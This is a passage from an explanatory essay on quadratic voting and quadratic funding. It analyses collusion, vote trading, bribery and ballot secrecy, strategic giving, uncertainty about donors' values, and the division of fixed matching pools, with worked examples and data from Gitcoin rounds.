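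Without Dora's statement, Emil's $17 would still outweigh Frank's $16, so her statement doesn't change the result and she pays nothing. Emil pays nothing for the same reason. Frank could block the motion by stating a loss of more than $34, but he would have to pay $34 to avoid a loss of $16.

Neither colluder gains by backing out, and Dora could do the same thing alone with two accounts. Weyl points out that in a large electorate, two people who don't know the other statements can name enormous values, so that each makes it almost impossible for the other's statement to be decisive.

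Charging people for the expected harm of their claims doesn't prevent collusion. The city's project is worth about $20 million in total. If two opponents each claim that they would lose $13 million, their combined claim of $26 million defeats the project. Yet each pays almost nothing, because neither claim alone would be likely to change the result.

QV at least makes Dora and Emil pay. In the example where each voter buys 0.1 votes per dollar of value, they would buy 1.3 votes each, beat Frank's 1.6 and pay $3.38 in total before refunds. They still win, so QV does little to protect a committee of three. Its advantage over VCG appears in large electorates, where other voters can respond to the threat of collusion by buying more votes. Under VCG, voters who know about the collusion have no reason to change the values they state.

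Majority rule is less vulnerable to collusion than quadratic voting in some ways and more vulnerable in others. Weyl notes that a coalition of extremists may achieve less under majority rule unless it is larger. But under majority rule its members have less reason to cheat on the coalition, other voters don't react to it, and people have a stronger incentive to form coalitions because they have no other way to gain influence.

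### Trades in which no member pays more

Weyl's colluders maximise their joint gain, which may require some of them to pay more than before. Georgescu and colleagues look for deals that voters who are more selfish would accept. In these deals, the vote totals stay the same, no participant pays more, and at least one pays less.

Voters on opposite sides can pay less for the same result by cancelling votes. Suppose five people plan to buy 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on a motion, where a minus sign means a vote against. The net total is 3 votes in favour, and together they pay $157. If they buy 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 votes instead, the net total is still 3, but they pay only $5.

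The definition leaves out refunds. If these five were the only voters, the last of them would pay $1 either way, but her refund would fall from $39 to $1. With a thousand other voters she would lose only about 15 cents. The colluders also have to trust each other. If buying nine votes against really was the second voter's best choice, he would gain about $81 on average by secretly buying them anyway.

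Voters can also trade support across options. In an example with three options, A plans to cast 6, 5 and −4 votes and B plans 10, 1 and −1. They switch to 7, 4 and −3 for A and 9, 2 and −2 for B. Every option keeps its total, while A's cost falls from 77 to 74 and B's from 102 to 89. Trades like this work because a voter saves money by moving a vote from an option where she has bought many to one where she has bought few. Georgescu and colleagues expect such opportunities in almost any real vote, since people rarely have the same preferences.

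Voters who collude can use the vote credits they save to buy more votes. For example, Rosa and Sam have 100 credits each, and Rosa cares only about one project and Sam only about another. If they each spend all their credits on their favourite, each project gets 10 votes. If they agree to each put 50 credits on each project, they each cast about 7.07 votes per project, so each project gets about 14.1.

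| | Votes for Rosa's project | Votes for Sam's project |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 10 |
| Both keep the agreement | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Rosa breaks it | 17.1 | 7.1 |

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that this is the best trade for two such voters, and that it multiplies each voter's influence by √2. The gain grows with more voters. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which three voters have three credits each and favour different projects. If each voter casts one vote for each of the three projects, every project gets three votes, instead of the √3 (about 1.7) it would get if each voter spent all three credits on their own favourite.

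The completed ballots don't reveal the trade. Rosa and Sam vote exactly like two people who support both projects equally.

An open alliance gains as many votes from a trade as a secret one, at the expense of voters who have no partner. Some would not call such trades collusion, however. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* gives the example of the Teamsters union and the American civil rights movement, whose alliance was open and legal.

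Rosa gets more votes for her project by breaking the agreement, whatever Sam does. Yu and colleagues argue that the trade is therefore most likely to last when the same people vote together repeatedly and can reward one another later. Changing the voters often would make the trade less attractive.

### A test of collusion under three rules

Yu and colleagues studied the trade for Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards projects after they have proved useful. A selected group of voters divides the money. Optimism used a quadratic rule in its first round, the average of the voters' allocations in its second, and versions of the median in later rounds.

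The study simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. It measured manipulation as the sum of the squared changes in the projects' percentage shares, divided by the sum of the squared original shares and multiplied by 100. It tested attacks by a few voters and attacks in which projects told their supporters how to vote.

| Rule | Score when voters attack | Score when projects attack |
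|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013 to 0.018 | About 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4 to 0.5 | 9,050 to 9,250 |
| Median | 0.04 to 0.07 | 9,140 to 9,300 |

The quadratic rule scored about 1.38 even without an attack, so the square roots changed the shares far more than two colluding voters did. Yu and colleagues conclude that quadratic voting resists manipulation much better than the other two rules.

The comparison isn't fair, because the attacks differ from rule to rule. Two voters split their credits between their favourites under the quadratic rule, while attackers under the other rules put nearly everything on their preferred projects. A score of around 9,200 is roughly what would result from four of the 374 projects taking all the money in equal shares. Under a simple average, that can happen only if almost every voter joins in. So the simulation is decent evidence that one pair among 133 voters does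 little harm under a quadratic rule, but it provides little evidence about how the three rules would perform against conspiracies of the same size.

### Bribery and the secret ballot

A briber needs to know that the people he pays voted as agreed, so the usual defence is a secret ballot. Buterin, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion, says that for a ballot to be secret enough, voters must be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to.

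Under QV, the number of votes each person buys has to stay secret too. In *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, Park and Rivest show that even an anonymous list of payments can help a briber. Suppose one vote costs a cent and he tells two people to spend exactly $42.13 each. If that unusual amount appears twice on the list, he can be fairly sure that they obeyed. He doesn't need to see which side they voted for, because he chose people who already agree with him. Even if he repays them in full, he gets about 130 votes for $84.26, while one person would pay $168.52 for the same number.

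Park and Rivest illustrate the secrecy they want by imagining a polling place that sells wax. A voter pays v² in cash for a block of weight v and drops it into the container for her side. Officials melt the contents before weighing them, which destroys all record of the individual blocks. The practical version uses encryption that lets officials add up votes and payments without reading individual ballots. Voters must still pay in cash, because bank records would show roughly how many votes each customer bought, and Park and Rivest also advise against cash machines at polling places.

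A poorly designed refund rule can undo all of this. If voters were paired by their place in the queue and each received the other's payment, two friends standing together could buy any number of votes at no net cost to the pair. Sharing the money equally among all voters avoids this.

Published totals can also reveal how individuals voted when people have different numbers of votes. If three voters are known to hold 4, 7 and 13 votes and one side gets 17, the voters with 4 and 13 must have chosen it. *B-Privacy* (2025) reports that attacks on raw totals succeeded in a range of DAOs, even though its model assumes that voters can't prove how they voted.

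Bribery is a practical concern in DAOs, where marketplaces for votes already operate. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the risk of systematic bribery rises as power becomes less concentrated. A square-root rule moves power from large holders to small ones, so it may help a briber who can buy small holders' votes cheaply. How much it helps depends on whether small holders raise their prices once their votes count for more.

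Secrecy also makes fraud harder to detect. Weyl expects the authorities to notice the large purchases that a serious fraud requires, but under Park and Rivest's scheme nobody can see who bought how many votes. Investigators would have to rely on identity checks and informers. Nor does secrecy stop friends who trust one another from colluding, or one person from voting from several accounts. Park and Rivest offer no remedy for voters who pool their money to buy votes more cheaply, and call the problem "an intrinsic issue for QV".

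## How a single donor gains under quadratic funding

A donor under quadratic funding (QF) can misreport by giving more or less than the honest amount. Whether she gains depends on how other donors respond and what they know. Suppose for now that the sponsor can pay any subsidy the formula requires, and that each donor acts alone and cares only about her own benefit and her own money.

### Why selfish donors can reach the right amount

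Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the donations to a project, so that the project receives S². When a donor who has given c dollars adds a little more, the project gains about S/√c dollars for each dollar she adds. With the earlier gifts of $1, $4 and $9, S is 6. A small extra gift therefore brings in about six times its size if it comes from the first donor, three times if from the second and twice if from the third.

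Write V(F) for what funding of F dollars is worth to one donor, and V′(F) for what one more dollar of funding is worth to her. She keeps giving until the funding that her last dollar brings in is worth exactly a dollar to her:

V′(F) × S/√c = 1, or V′(F) = √c/S

The right-hand side is her share of the sum of square roots. All the donors' shares add up to one, so one more dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to them combined. This is Buterin and colleagues' entire proof of optimality. They assume that extra funding is always worth something, but less and less as the total grows. Another dollar would therefore be worth more than a dollar to the group if funding were lower, and less than a dollar if it were higher.

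The formula needs the square to provide the right amount of funding. If it instead took the pth root of each donation and raised the sum to the power p, a hundred equal donors would stop giving when another dollar of funding was worth 100^(2−p) dollars to them together. That is $10 when p is 1.5, $1 when p is 2, and one cent when p is 3. *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) proves the general result that, within this family of formulas, powers below 2 provide too little funding and powers above 2 provide too much.

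The proof establishes a Nash equilibrium among donors who know one another's preferences, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is strategyproof. A donor's best gift depends on S, and therefore on what everyone else gives.

There can be a second equilibrium, in which nobody gives anything. Suppose a project would benefit 100 people. The first dollar of funding is worth 50 cents to each of them, and each further dollar is worth about 1% less than the one before. A lone donor attracts no subsidy, so she would pay a dollar for 50 cents of benefit. If nobody else gives, she won't either, although the first dollar would be worth $50 to the group. In the good equilibrium, each person gives about 4 cents and the project receives $391.

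A tiny donation is enough to break the bad equilibrium. If one person gives a cent, the next does best to give about a cent too, the third about four cents, and so on. Buterin and colleagues call this a weak cold-start problem. The problem is more serious for a project like a bridge, which is worthless until the money covers most of its cost. They suggest letting people withdraw their donations until the project reaches a threshold, so that nobody risks paying for a bridge that is never finished.

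### When other people's gifts matter

Suppose a project's funding, F, is worth 2b√F to a donor, where b measures how much she cares about the project. Since √F equals S, the sum of the square roots of all donations, each unit she adds to S is worth 2b to her. Donating s² dollars adds s to S, so her net gain is 2bs − s², which is largest when s = b. Her best donation is therefore b², however much the others give. If b is 3, she gives $9.

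Now suppose funding is worth b ln F to her. Her best donation then satisfies √c × S = b, so she gives less when the others give more. If b is 8 and the square roots of the others' gifts add up to 0, 2 or 10, she gives $8, $4 or 55 cents.

Two effects pull in opposite directions. When others give more, each dollar she gives attracts a larger subsidy, but the project is already better funded, so each extra dollar of funding is worth less to her. Which effect wins depends on the *elasticity* of her marginal value, meaning the percentage by which V′ falls when funding rises by 1%. Freitas and Maldonado show that the effects cancel when this elasticity is one half:

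| Value of funding F to the donor | Elasticity | When others give more, she gives |
|---|---|---|
| (4b/3) × F^(3/4) | 1/4 | More |
| 2b√F | 1/2 | The same |
| b ln F | 1 | Less |

In the middle row, giving b² is a dominant strategy, so if everyone's values have this form, QF is strategyproof and identical to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, as the uniqueness theorems for efficient strategyproof rules require. For example, suppose the other donors' b's add up to 3. Without the donor, the project gets $9, which is worth $18 to the others, for a net benefit of $9 after its full cost. If she joins with a b of 2, the project gets $25, which is worth $30 to the others, for a net benefit of $5. Her joining therefore reduces the net benefit to the others, including the sponsor, by $4, which is exactly what she gives.

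### Committing before the others

When donors respond to one another's gifts, one donor can gain by influencing what the others give. Suppose $F of funding for a project is worth 8 ln F dollars each to Gina and Hugo. If they give at the same time, each gives $4 and the project gets $16, which is the right amount.

Suppose instead that Gina gives $1 first and makes it clear that she won't add to it. Hugo's best response is to raise his gift to about $5.63, and the project gets $11.37.

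| | Both give at once | Gina commits to $1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina's gift | $4.00 | $1.00 | −$3.00 |
| Hugo's gift | $4.00 | $5.63 | +$1.63 |
| Subsidy | $8.00 | $4.74 | −$3.26 |
| Gina's net benefit | $18.18 | $18.45 | +$0.27 |
| Hugo's net benefit | $18.18 | $13.82 | −$4.36 |
| Total welfare, after the subsidy | $28.36 | $27.53 | −$0.83 |

Committing to $1 means giving less than is best for her. If she commits to $1.89, she gains 42 cents and total welfare falls by 34 cents. If she commits to giving nothing, she is $1.55 worse off than if both donors had given at the same time, because the project then has only one donor and gets no subsidy.

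QF makes this trick far less profitable than it is without a subsidy, but doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. Under plain donations, these two people would provide $8 between them. If Gina can commit to giving nothing, Hugo will pay the whole $8, and she saves the $4 that an equal split would have cost her. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* analysed this kind of game and found that giving in sequence can reduce the total but never increases it.

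Gina's plan also works only if Hugo believes she won't give more. Once he has given $5.63, her best choice is to raise her gift to $3.54, so he should wait if the platform lets her add money later. Hugo must also act purely in his own interest. If he is annoyed and gives $5.00 instead of $5.63, he loses 3 cents, and her 27-cent gain becomes a 39-cent loss.

*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* tested Varian's game with pairs of people making ordinary donations. Giving in sequence reduced the total, as predicted, but people who gave second sometimes punished a low first gift by giving less than was in their own interest. First donors therefore gave more than the theory predicts, and the expected advantage of going first didn't appear. Under QF, punishment costs the second donor little and has a large effect, so it should work at least as well there.

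Sometimes a donor gains by committing to give *more*. Suppose funding of F is worth (4/3) × F^(3/4) to each of two donors, as in the first row of the table of elasticities with b equal to 1. If they give at the same time, each again gives $4 and the project gets $16. If one first commits to giving $9, the other raises her gift to $5.30 and the project gets $28.12. The first donor gains 61 cents and the second gains $4.31, but the sponsor pays an extra $5.82, so total welfare falls by 89 cents. Freitas, in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, suspects that repeated rounds would encourage people to give generously to draw in others, which would amount to collusion without any agreement.

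One way to stop donors from moving first is to have a computer adjust their donations for them. Buterin and colleagues suggest that each person could state how much she would give for every possible level of the others' donations, and the system would then calculate an equilibrium. Freitas studied a similar version, in which donors report their entire value functions, and found that they generally have a reason to lie because each person's report changes what the system makes the others give.

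If Gina claims a b of 4.94 instead of her true 8, the system sets her gift at $1.89 and she gains the same 42 cents as before. If Hugo reasons the same way, each claims 5.33, the project gets $10.67, and each is $1.91 worse off than if both had told the truth.

In a group of 100 such donors, one who alone understates her value gives 2 cents instead of 8 and gains only 2 cents. But every donor has the same incentive, and in equilibrium each claims about half her true value. The project then gets $402 instead of $800, and total welfare falls by about $153.

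### Donors who don't know one another's values

Buterin and colleagues list the handling of private information among QF's advantages over earlier quadratic schemes, although their proof assumes that donors know one another's preferences. Freitas and Maldonado show that QF handles private information only in special cases.

Suppose Gina's b is still 8, but Hugo's is equally likely to be 4 or 12 and only he knows which. The right amount of funding is the sum of their b's, so it is either $12 or $20. Gina would give $5.33 if she knew that Hugo's b was 4, and $3.20 if she knew that it was 12. Since she doesn't know, she gives $4.31. The project ends up with $10.83 when it should get $12, and $21.66 when it should get $20. Even though nobody has tried to manipulate the outcome, the average loss is 6 cents.

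Freitas and Maldonado prove that such errors are almost unavoidable, assuming that each person has a finite number of possible preferences and that every combination of them could occur.

The first result is that if a project should get nothing under some combination of preferences and something under another, QF can't provide the right amount in every case. As long as an unenthusiastic donor thinks that others may be giving, her first fraction of a cent attracts enough subsidy to make it worth giving. If everybody turns out to be unenthusiastic, they will all have given a little, and a project that should have received nothing gets funded.

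If the project always deserves some funding and only one person's preferences are uncertain, QF is efficient only when the others' combined marginal value is proportional to 1/√F at every funding level F that might turn out to be right. Gina's values don't meet this condition. Another dollar of funding is worth 67 cents to her when the project has $12, so it would have to be worth 52 cents when the project has $20, but it is worth only 40 cents. Freitas and Maldonado call the requirement a knife-edge condition because an ordinary value function would satisfy it only by coincidence.

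Freitas and Maldonado also consider the case where everyone's marginal value has the same elasticity and at least one person's b is uncertain. QF is then efficient if and only if the elasticity is one half. At that elasticity, each donor's best gift doesn't depend on what others give, so in this family of preferences QF is efficient under private information exactly when it is strategyproof. They see a practical test in this result. If real donors don't change their gifts when others give more or less, QF should work well.

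### How large the errors are

Freitas and Maldonado judge the size of the loss by comparing QF with a planner who knows only the odds and provides whatever amount is best on average. In the example of Gina and Hugo, the planner would always provide $16 and lose 51 cents on average. QF loses about an eighth as much.

They then calculate the losses for groups of up to 200 people, in which each person's b is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

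| Elasticity | QF's loss in dollars as the group grows | QF's loss relative to the planner's, in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Grows faster and faster | About 0.25 |
| 0.499 | Grows steadily | Close to 0 |
| 1 | Levels off | About 1 |
| 1.5 | Falls, possibly to zero | Nearly 4 |

In a large group, the square root of each gift is proportional to the donor's b, so funding varies with the square of the sum of the donors' b's. If that sum is 1% higher than expected, QF provides about 2% more money. With an elasticity of η, the right increase is (1/η)%, and the planner, who can't see the difference, provides no increase. Losses grow with the square of the error, so the ratio of QF's loss to the planner's, shown in the last column, approaches (2η − 1)².

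QF therefore does better than the planner in large groups when the elasticity is below 1 and worse when it is above 1. Freitas and Maldonado note that economists often use 1.5 for private consumption. If the same figure applies to public goods, a sponsor with a good estimate of average demand would do better to pay for the project directly than to use QF.

QF compares better with the planner when there are only two people. In one set of calculations, the second person's b is 1 and the first person's is either 1 or 2. QF's loss is largest when the two possibilities are about equally likely, but it is only 5% to 11% of the planner's, at elasticities of 1/4 and 1. Raising the higher value from 2 towards 50 makes the first person's preferences more uncertain and increases QF's loss in dollars. The planner's loss grows faster, because the gift of the person who knows her own value carries more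 information when that value could be very high. But even with two people, QF can do worse than the planner at an elasticity of 1.5.

Freitas and Maldonado find these results surprising because quadratic voting (QV) becomes efficient in large electorates even when values are private. Part of the contrast arises because the theorem about QV concerns the *share* of attainable welfare lost, whereas Freitas and Maldonado ask whether the loss in dollars goes to zero. QV can fail by that standard too. In the earlier example of a city voting on a project, the expected loss stays at $400 however large the city grows.

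However, QF looks much better when its loss is measured as a share of the money spent. With 200 people, the pattern above implies a loss of less than 0.1% of the project's funding at all four elasticities, and this percentage halves each time the group doubles in size.

Those small percentages depend on people's preferences being independent, which makes the total nearly predictable in a large group. If a project turns out to be 20% more popular than all its donors expected, and their values are logarithmic like Gina's, QF provides 44% more money than expected instead of 20% more. This wastes almost 2% of the right amount of funding, and a larger group doesn't reduce the waste. QV has some protection against such errors because a yes-or-no vote comes out right as long as the right side wins, whereas every error in QF changes the amount of funding.

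### When donors pay for the subsidy

The optimality proof also assumes that donors ignore the cost of the subsidy. This is reasonable if a philanthropist pays, but less so if the money comes from the donors' own taxes.

Suppose a hundred people value a project equally and split the tax that pays for the subsidy equally. When one of them gives an extra dollar, the project gets about $100 more, $99 of it from taxes. Her share of the tax is 99 cents, so giving the dollar costs her $1.99. She stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth $1.99 to the group instead of $1. If each person values F dollars of funding at 8 ln F dollars, the project gets $402 instead of $800.

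In general, if a donor pays a fraction λ of the subsidy, her best gift satisfies

V′(F) − λ = (1 − λ) × √c/S

Buterin and colleagues add this up over everyone. If each person's λ is small, the combined value of another dollar settles near 1 + Λ, where Λ is the sum of all the λ's. When taxes on the group cover the whole subsidy, Λ is 1, so that value is about $2. The project is then seriously underfunded, but under plain donations the same hundred people would provide only $8.

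The effect nearly disappears for projects that benefit a small part of the public. If the hundred donors live in a city of 10,000 taxpayers, each pays only about one cent of the $99. They stop giving when another dollar is worth $1.01 to them, and the project gets $792. Tax funding therefore favors projects with narrow appeal, because a project that benefits the whole city gets only about half of what it should. Buterin and colleagues describe the underfunding as equal across projects, but they consider a version of QF in which people can also give *against* a project.

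### Giving against a project

Some projects do harm. Suppose F dollars of funding is worth $6√F to one supporter and $8√F to another, but does $4√F of harm to an opponent. The supporters give $9 and $16, and the project gets $49. Counting the harm, the right amount is only $25.

If negative contributions are allowed, a donor can have the square root of her gift subtracted from the sum instead of added. The opponent's best choice is to spend $4, which reduces the sum from 7 to 5 and the funding from $49 to $25. He spends $4 to avoid $8 of harm, and total welfare rises by $4. Buterin and colleagues show that, in general, the condition for each person's best gift keeps the same form, with a minus sign for opponents, so the combined value of another dollar of funding is again exactly one dollar.

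Their formula needs a correction when the opponents outspend the supporters, because the square of a negative sum is positive. In *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, Buterin sets the funding to zero in that case. To explain the subsidy, he points out that a project receives exactly what a single opponent would have to pay to cancel all the donations in its favour.

Negative contributions are a problem when taxes pay for the subsidies, because people who get nothing from a project can use them to lower their tax bills. In the city of 10,000, each of the 9,900 people who don't benefit would gain by spending less than a thousandth of a cent against the project, and together they would cut its funding from $792 to about $400. Buterin and colleagues expect that most people wouldn't bother to make such tiny contributions. That is probably right for individuals, but a campaign against public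 spending could contribute on their behalf.

Buterin says the most common objection to negative votes is that they create "bad vibes", and he suggests working harder to keep them anonymous. Gitcoin, a platform that uses QF to fund open-source software, tried negative voting in its fifth round and later wrote that it "didn't fare well".

### The size of the bill

Even when donors pay no tax, the sponsor has to find the money for the match. The sponsor provides 90% of a project's funding when ten people give equal amounts, and 99.9% when a thousand do. Freitas concludes that QF helps someone who already has the money learn what people want, but is a poor way to raise money from them.

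A single donor can also increase a project's funding by much more than they give. If a thousand people give $1 each, the project gets $1 million. If one of them gives $2 instead, it gets another $829. Freitas doubts that ordinary donors would work out such effects, and expects them to give the amount they want to contribute and hope for a good match. Such donors wouldn't manipulate QF, but they wouldn't bring about the efficient equilibrium either.

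The subsidy grows fastest for projects with many donors who give similar amounts. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, Pasquini (2020) examined Gitcoin's records and found that the matching money ran out early in its funding rounds.

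## Dividing a fixed matching pool

Few sponsors can pay whatever the QF formula requires. A typical Gitcoin round distributes between $50,000 and $200,000, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025). Even the much larger round for Ethereum security projects that closed in May 2026 had a fixed pool of 637 ETH for 134 projects (EtherWorld, *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool*). The organiser can reduce the subsidies either by setting a lower rate in advance or by dividing up the pool afterwards. The two methods can produce identical payments, but they give donors different incentives.

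### Two ways to shrink the subsidy

Buterin and colleagues propose mixing QF with ordinary donations. The sponsor chooses a weight α between 0 and 1. If a project's donations add up to C and their square roots add up to S, it receives

F = αS² + (1 − α)C

This equals the donations plus a fraction α of the full QF subsidy. Buterin and colleagues call the rule capital-constrained quadratic funding.

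Gitcoin instead works out every project's full subsidy, then scales them all by the same factor so that they add up to the pool. Suppose the pool is $195 and there are two projects:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Ten giving $1 each | Four giving $25 each |
| Donations | $10 | $100 |
| Full QF subsidy | $90 | $300 |
| Subsidy from the pool | $45 | $150 |
| Total received | $55 | $250 |

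The full subsidies come to $390, twice the pool, so each project gets half of its full subsidy. An α of 1/2 would have given the same result. Pasquini shows that, in general, if the full subsidies add up to k times the pool, scaling gives the same result as a mixture with α equal to 1/k.

The difference appears when an eleventh person gives $1 to A, which raises A's full subsidy to $110. If the sponsor has fixed α at 1/2, A's subsidy rises to $55, B keeps its $150 and the sponsor pays $10 more. If the pool is fixed, A's subsidy rises to $52.32 and the new donation reduces B's by $7.32, to $142.68.

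Some organisers share the pool in proportion to S² instead of the full subsidy, which lets one person cheat alone. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) describes the matching calculation this way. If someone lists a project and gives it $100 of her own money, its full QF subsidy is zero because it has only one donor. But its S² is 100, one sixth of the total for A, B and her project, so it takes $32.50 from the pool. Matt Thomas, in *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source*, points out that anyone who can list a project can profit in this way.

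### What a fixed weight does to funding

Thomas also objects, correctly, that the mixture isn't efficient unless α is 1, but no rule can fund every project properly with too little money. A more useful test is whether the available money goes where it is worth most, so that another dollar would be worth the same in every project.

Under the mixture, when a donor who has given c adds a little more, her project gains αS/√c + 1 − α dollars for each dollar she adds. She stops giving when

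V′(F) × (αS/√c + 1 − α) = 1

If many people give similar amounts, S is much larger than √c, so the 1 − α term hardly matters and each donor's V′(F) is about √c/(αS). Summing this over all donors, as in the optimality proof for full QF, gives 1/α instead of 1. If α is 0.1, people stop giving when another dollar of funding would be worth about $10 to them combined.

The approximation is poor for small groups. These are the exact figures for donors with identical preferences:

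| Number of donors | Combined value of another dollar, α = 0.1 | Same, plain donations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.26 | $10 |
| 100 | $9.17 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $9.91 | $1,000 |

So money is divided well between the two larger groups. The group of ten gets relatively too much, since moving a dollar from its project to the largest group's would gain $4.65. Unequal gifts have a similar effect. If nine of the ten people give $1 and the tenth gives $81, the $5.26 falls to $4.24. The mixture therefore works well when every project has many more than 1/α donors and no single donor dominates. Buterin and colleagues add that the extra money for small groups comes mostly from the donors themselves, so the sponsor needn't worry much about it.

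The sponsor still has to choose α. Buterin and colleagues suggest a value that just uses up the budget. Freitas notes in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* that finding this value in advance requires knowing the donors' preferences, which the sponsor is running the round to discover. A cautiously low α leaves money unspent. Calculating α after the round amounts to scaling, which the efficiency result for a fixed α doesn't cover.

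Thomas would fix α and stop matching when the money runs out, which he says preserves the mixture's advantages. But donors would then have a reason to rush, because each early gift uses up money that could have matched a later one.

### When a gift counts against other projects

With a fixed pool, each donor's best gift depends on every other donation in the round, including those to other projects. The next table shows how much project A or B gains per extra dollar when an existing donor gives slightly more. It also shows how much another dollar of funding for each project must be worth to its donors combined, if they care only about their own project and have all chosen their best gifts.

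| Rule | Gain to A | Gain to B | Value of another dollar for A | Value of another dollar for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full QF | $10.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| α fixed at 1/2 | $5.50 | $2.50 | $1.82 | $1.60 |
| Fixed pool of $195 | $4.46 | $1.35 | $2.24 | $2.97 |

An extra dollar for B raises its full subsidy by $3, which scaling by half reduces to $1.50. But the larger claim also lowers the scaling factor for the $300 B was already due, so B gains only 35 cents on top of the dollar itself. Donors to a project that already takes most of the pool therefore have little reason to give more, and the project ends up relatively underfunded. This matters less in a round with hundreds of projects, where a project with 1% of the pool loses only 1% of the extra subsidy.

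Donors who like several projects face a stronger temptation. Suppose Iris values funding of F dollars at √F for project A and 2√F for project B. Under full QF, her best gifts are 25 cents to A and $1 to B, whatever others give. With the fixed pool, A has $55 and B has $250 before she gives anything, so another dollar of funding is worth 6.7 cents to her at A and 6.3 cents at B. If she gives $1 to B, B gains $5.19 but A loses $4.19, leaving her only 4 cents better off before counting the dollar she spent. Her best choice is to give B nothing and A a fraction of a cent, even though she values the same amount of funding twice as much at B.

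Thomas notes that, in general, people who like both a popular and an unpopular project have a reason to support the unpopular one. This also removes the special case in which QF is strategyproof, because Iris's values have the form that made her best gift independent of other people's.

Buterin and colleagues' analysis of taxes also applies when projects compete for a fixed matching pool. Their λ can represent what a donor loses when other projects lose a dollar of subsidy. If that dollar would have brought her 5 cents of benefit, she behaves as if she paid 5% of the subsidy in tax.

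Donations from friends can also change how a fixed pool is divided. Miller and colleagues compare a project that benefits two people with one that benefits a single person, who has many friends willing to donate for his sake. If he has nine such friends and everyone gives $1, the full subsidies are $2 and $90. With unlimited matching money, the pair's project would still get its $2. If the pool is too small to pay both subsidies in full, his project gets 98% of it, and that share approaches 100% as he gains friends.

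Miller and colleagues call this inefficient because they count only direct benefits. If value means whatever people would pay, the friends' goodwill also counts, and the result looks better. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who helped to run Gitcoin rounds. When asked an open question about what they liked and disliked, six complained that QF gave too much to the most popular projects, though this doesn't show that those projects deserved less.

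### How quickly the money runs out

The subsidy grows so fast because it depends on *pairs* of donors. Pasquini shows that each pair giving c₁ and c₂ to the same project adds 2√(c₁c₂) to its full subsidy. If ten people give $1 each, they form 45 pairs and the full subsidy is $90. If twenty people do, they form 190 pairs and it is $380.

The full subsidy for all projects also depends on how much donors' choices overlap. If ten people have $10 each, the full subsidy is $900 whether they all give to one project or all spread their money evenly over the same ten projects. If each supports a different project, the subsidy is zero. Pasquini proves that the subsidy is highest when everybody divides their money in the same proportions. He notes that Gitcoin introduced a feature in 2020 that let people copy somebody else's whole list of donations, which would increase the subsidy.

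He examined two Gitcoin rounds from that year. The September and October round had 1,234 donors and 249 projects, and each main category began with a pool of 120,000 DAI, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. Donors made about 8,450 gifts, with a median of 4.75 DAI and an average of about 25. Four fifths of the gifts were below 10 DAI. The average donor supported nearly seven projects, and a fifth of donors supported more than ten.

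In the main categories, the full subsidies exceeded the pool in less than four days of a round that lasted more than two weeks. By the end, they were close to 20 times the pool for applications and infrastructure and about 12 times the pool for community projects. The December round had four times as many donors and smaller pools. Its ratios approached 50 for applications and infrastructure and 120 for community projects, so a community project received less than 1% of its full subsidy.

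Donors may have noticed the match shrinking and given less. Pasquini found that gifts to the same project were smaller when k, the ratio of full subsidies to the pool, was higher. He estimated that a rise in k from 1 to 20 would reduce a gift of 9 DAI to about 5.80 DAI. However, k rises during a round, so the gifts may have been smaller because late donors are less generous.

A surprise 25% increase in the main pools was a cleaner test, and it had no detectable effect on gifts. This is only weak evidence that donors ignore the match, because the expected effect was small. If k had been 10, the increase would have cut it to 8, which by Pasquini's estimate would have raised a typical gift of 4.75 DAI by less than 30 cents.

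He also calculated what another dollar would be worth to each project's donors if they had all chosen their best gifts and taken k as given. In a small category where k ended near 2, the average was $1.93, with a standard deviation of 11 cents across projects. For community projects in December, the average was $25.11 and the standard deviation $21.21. The values varied more across projects when the budget was tighter. He assumed that donors calculated carefully, though, and someone who gives $5 to every project she recognises reveals little about what another dollar is worth to her.

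### Paying to steer the pool

*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) proposes paying projects only from the pool, in proportion to S². The organiser would keep the donations for a later round, so donors would be paying only to influence how the sponsor's money is divided. In the example, A would get $39 and B $156, and the donors' $110 would go towards the next pool.

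Pasquini assumes people know one another's preferences. A donor gives to a project only if another dollar is worth more to her there than if it were spread over all the projects in their current proportions. Giving therefore moves money towards projects where it is worth more than average, and Pasquini concludes that the value of another dollar tends to become equal across projects.

That conclusion doesn't follow, even with perfect information. His proof takes a condition that holds only for a project's own donors and adds it up as if everyone gave to every project. Nobody would give to every project, because a person who did could trim her gifts so that S fell by the same percentage everywhere, saving money without changing how the pool was split.

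The two-project round is a counterexample. Suppose F dollars of funding for A is worth 12.5 ln F to each of its ten donors, F dollars for B is worth 500 ln F to each of its four, and neither group cares about the other's project. In equilibrium, each of A's donors gives $1 and each of B's gives $25. Another dollar for A would then be worth $3.21 to its donors combined, while another dollar for B would be worth $12.82 to its donors combined. The best split would give A about $11.50 and B about $183.50.

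The proposal also gives people a reason to avoid the platform. When one of B's donors gives $25 through it, B's funding rises by only $21, from $135 to $156. If she gave the $25 directly, B would have $160. But under Buterin and colleagues' mixture, a gift through the platform always adds at least as much as a direct one.

### Caps on each project's subsidy

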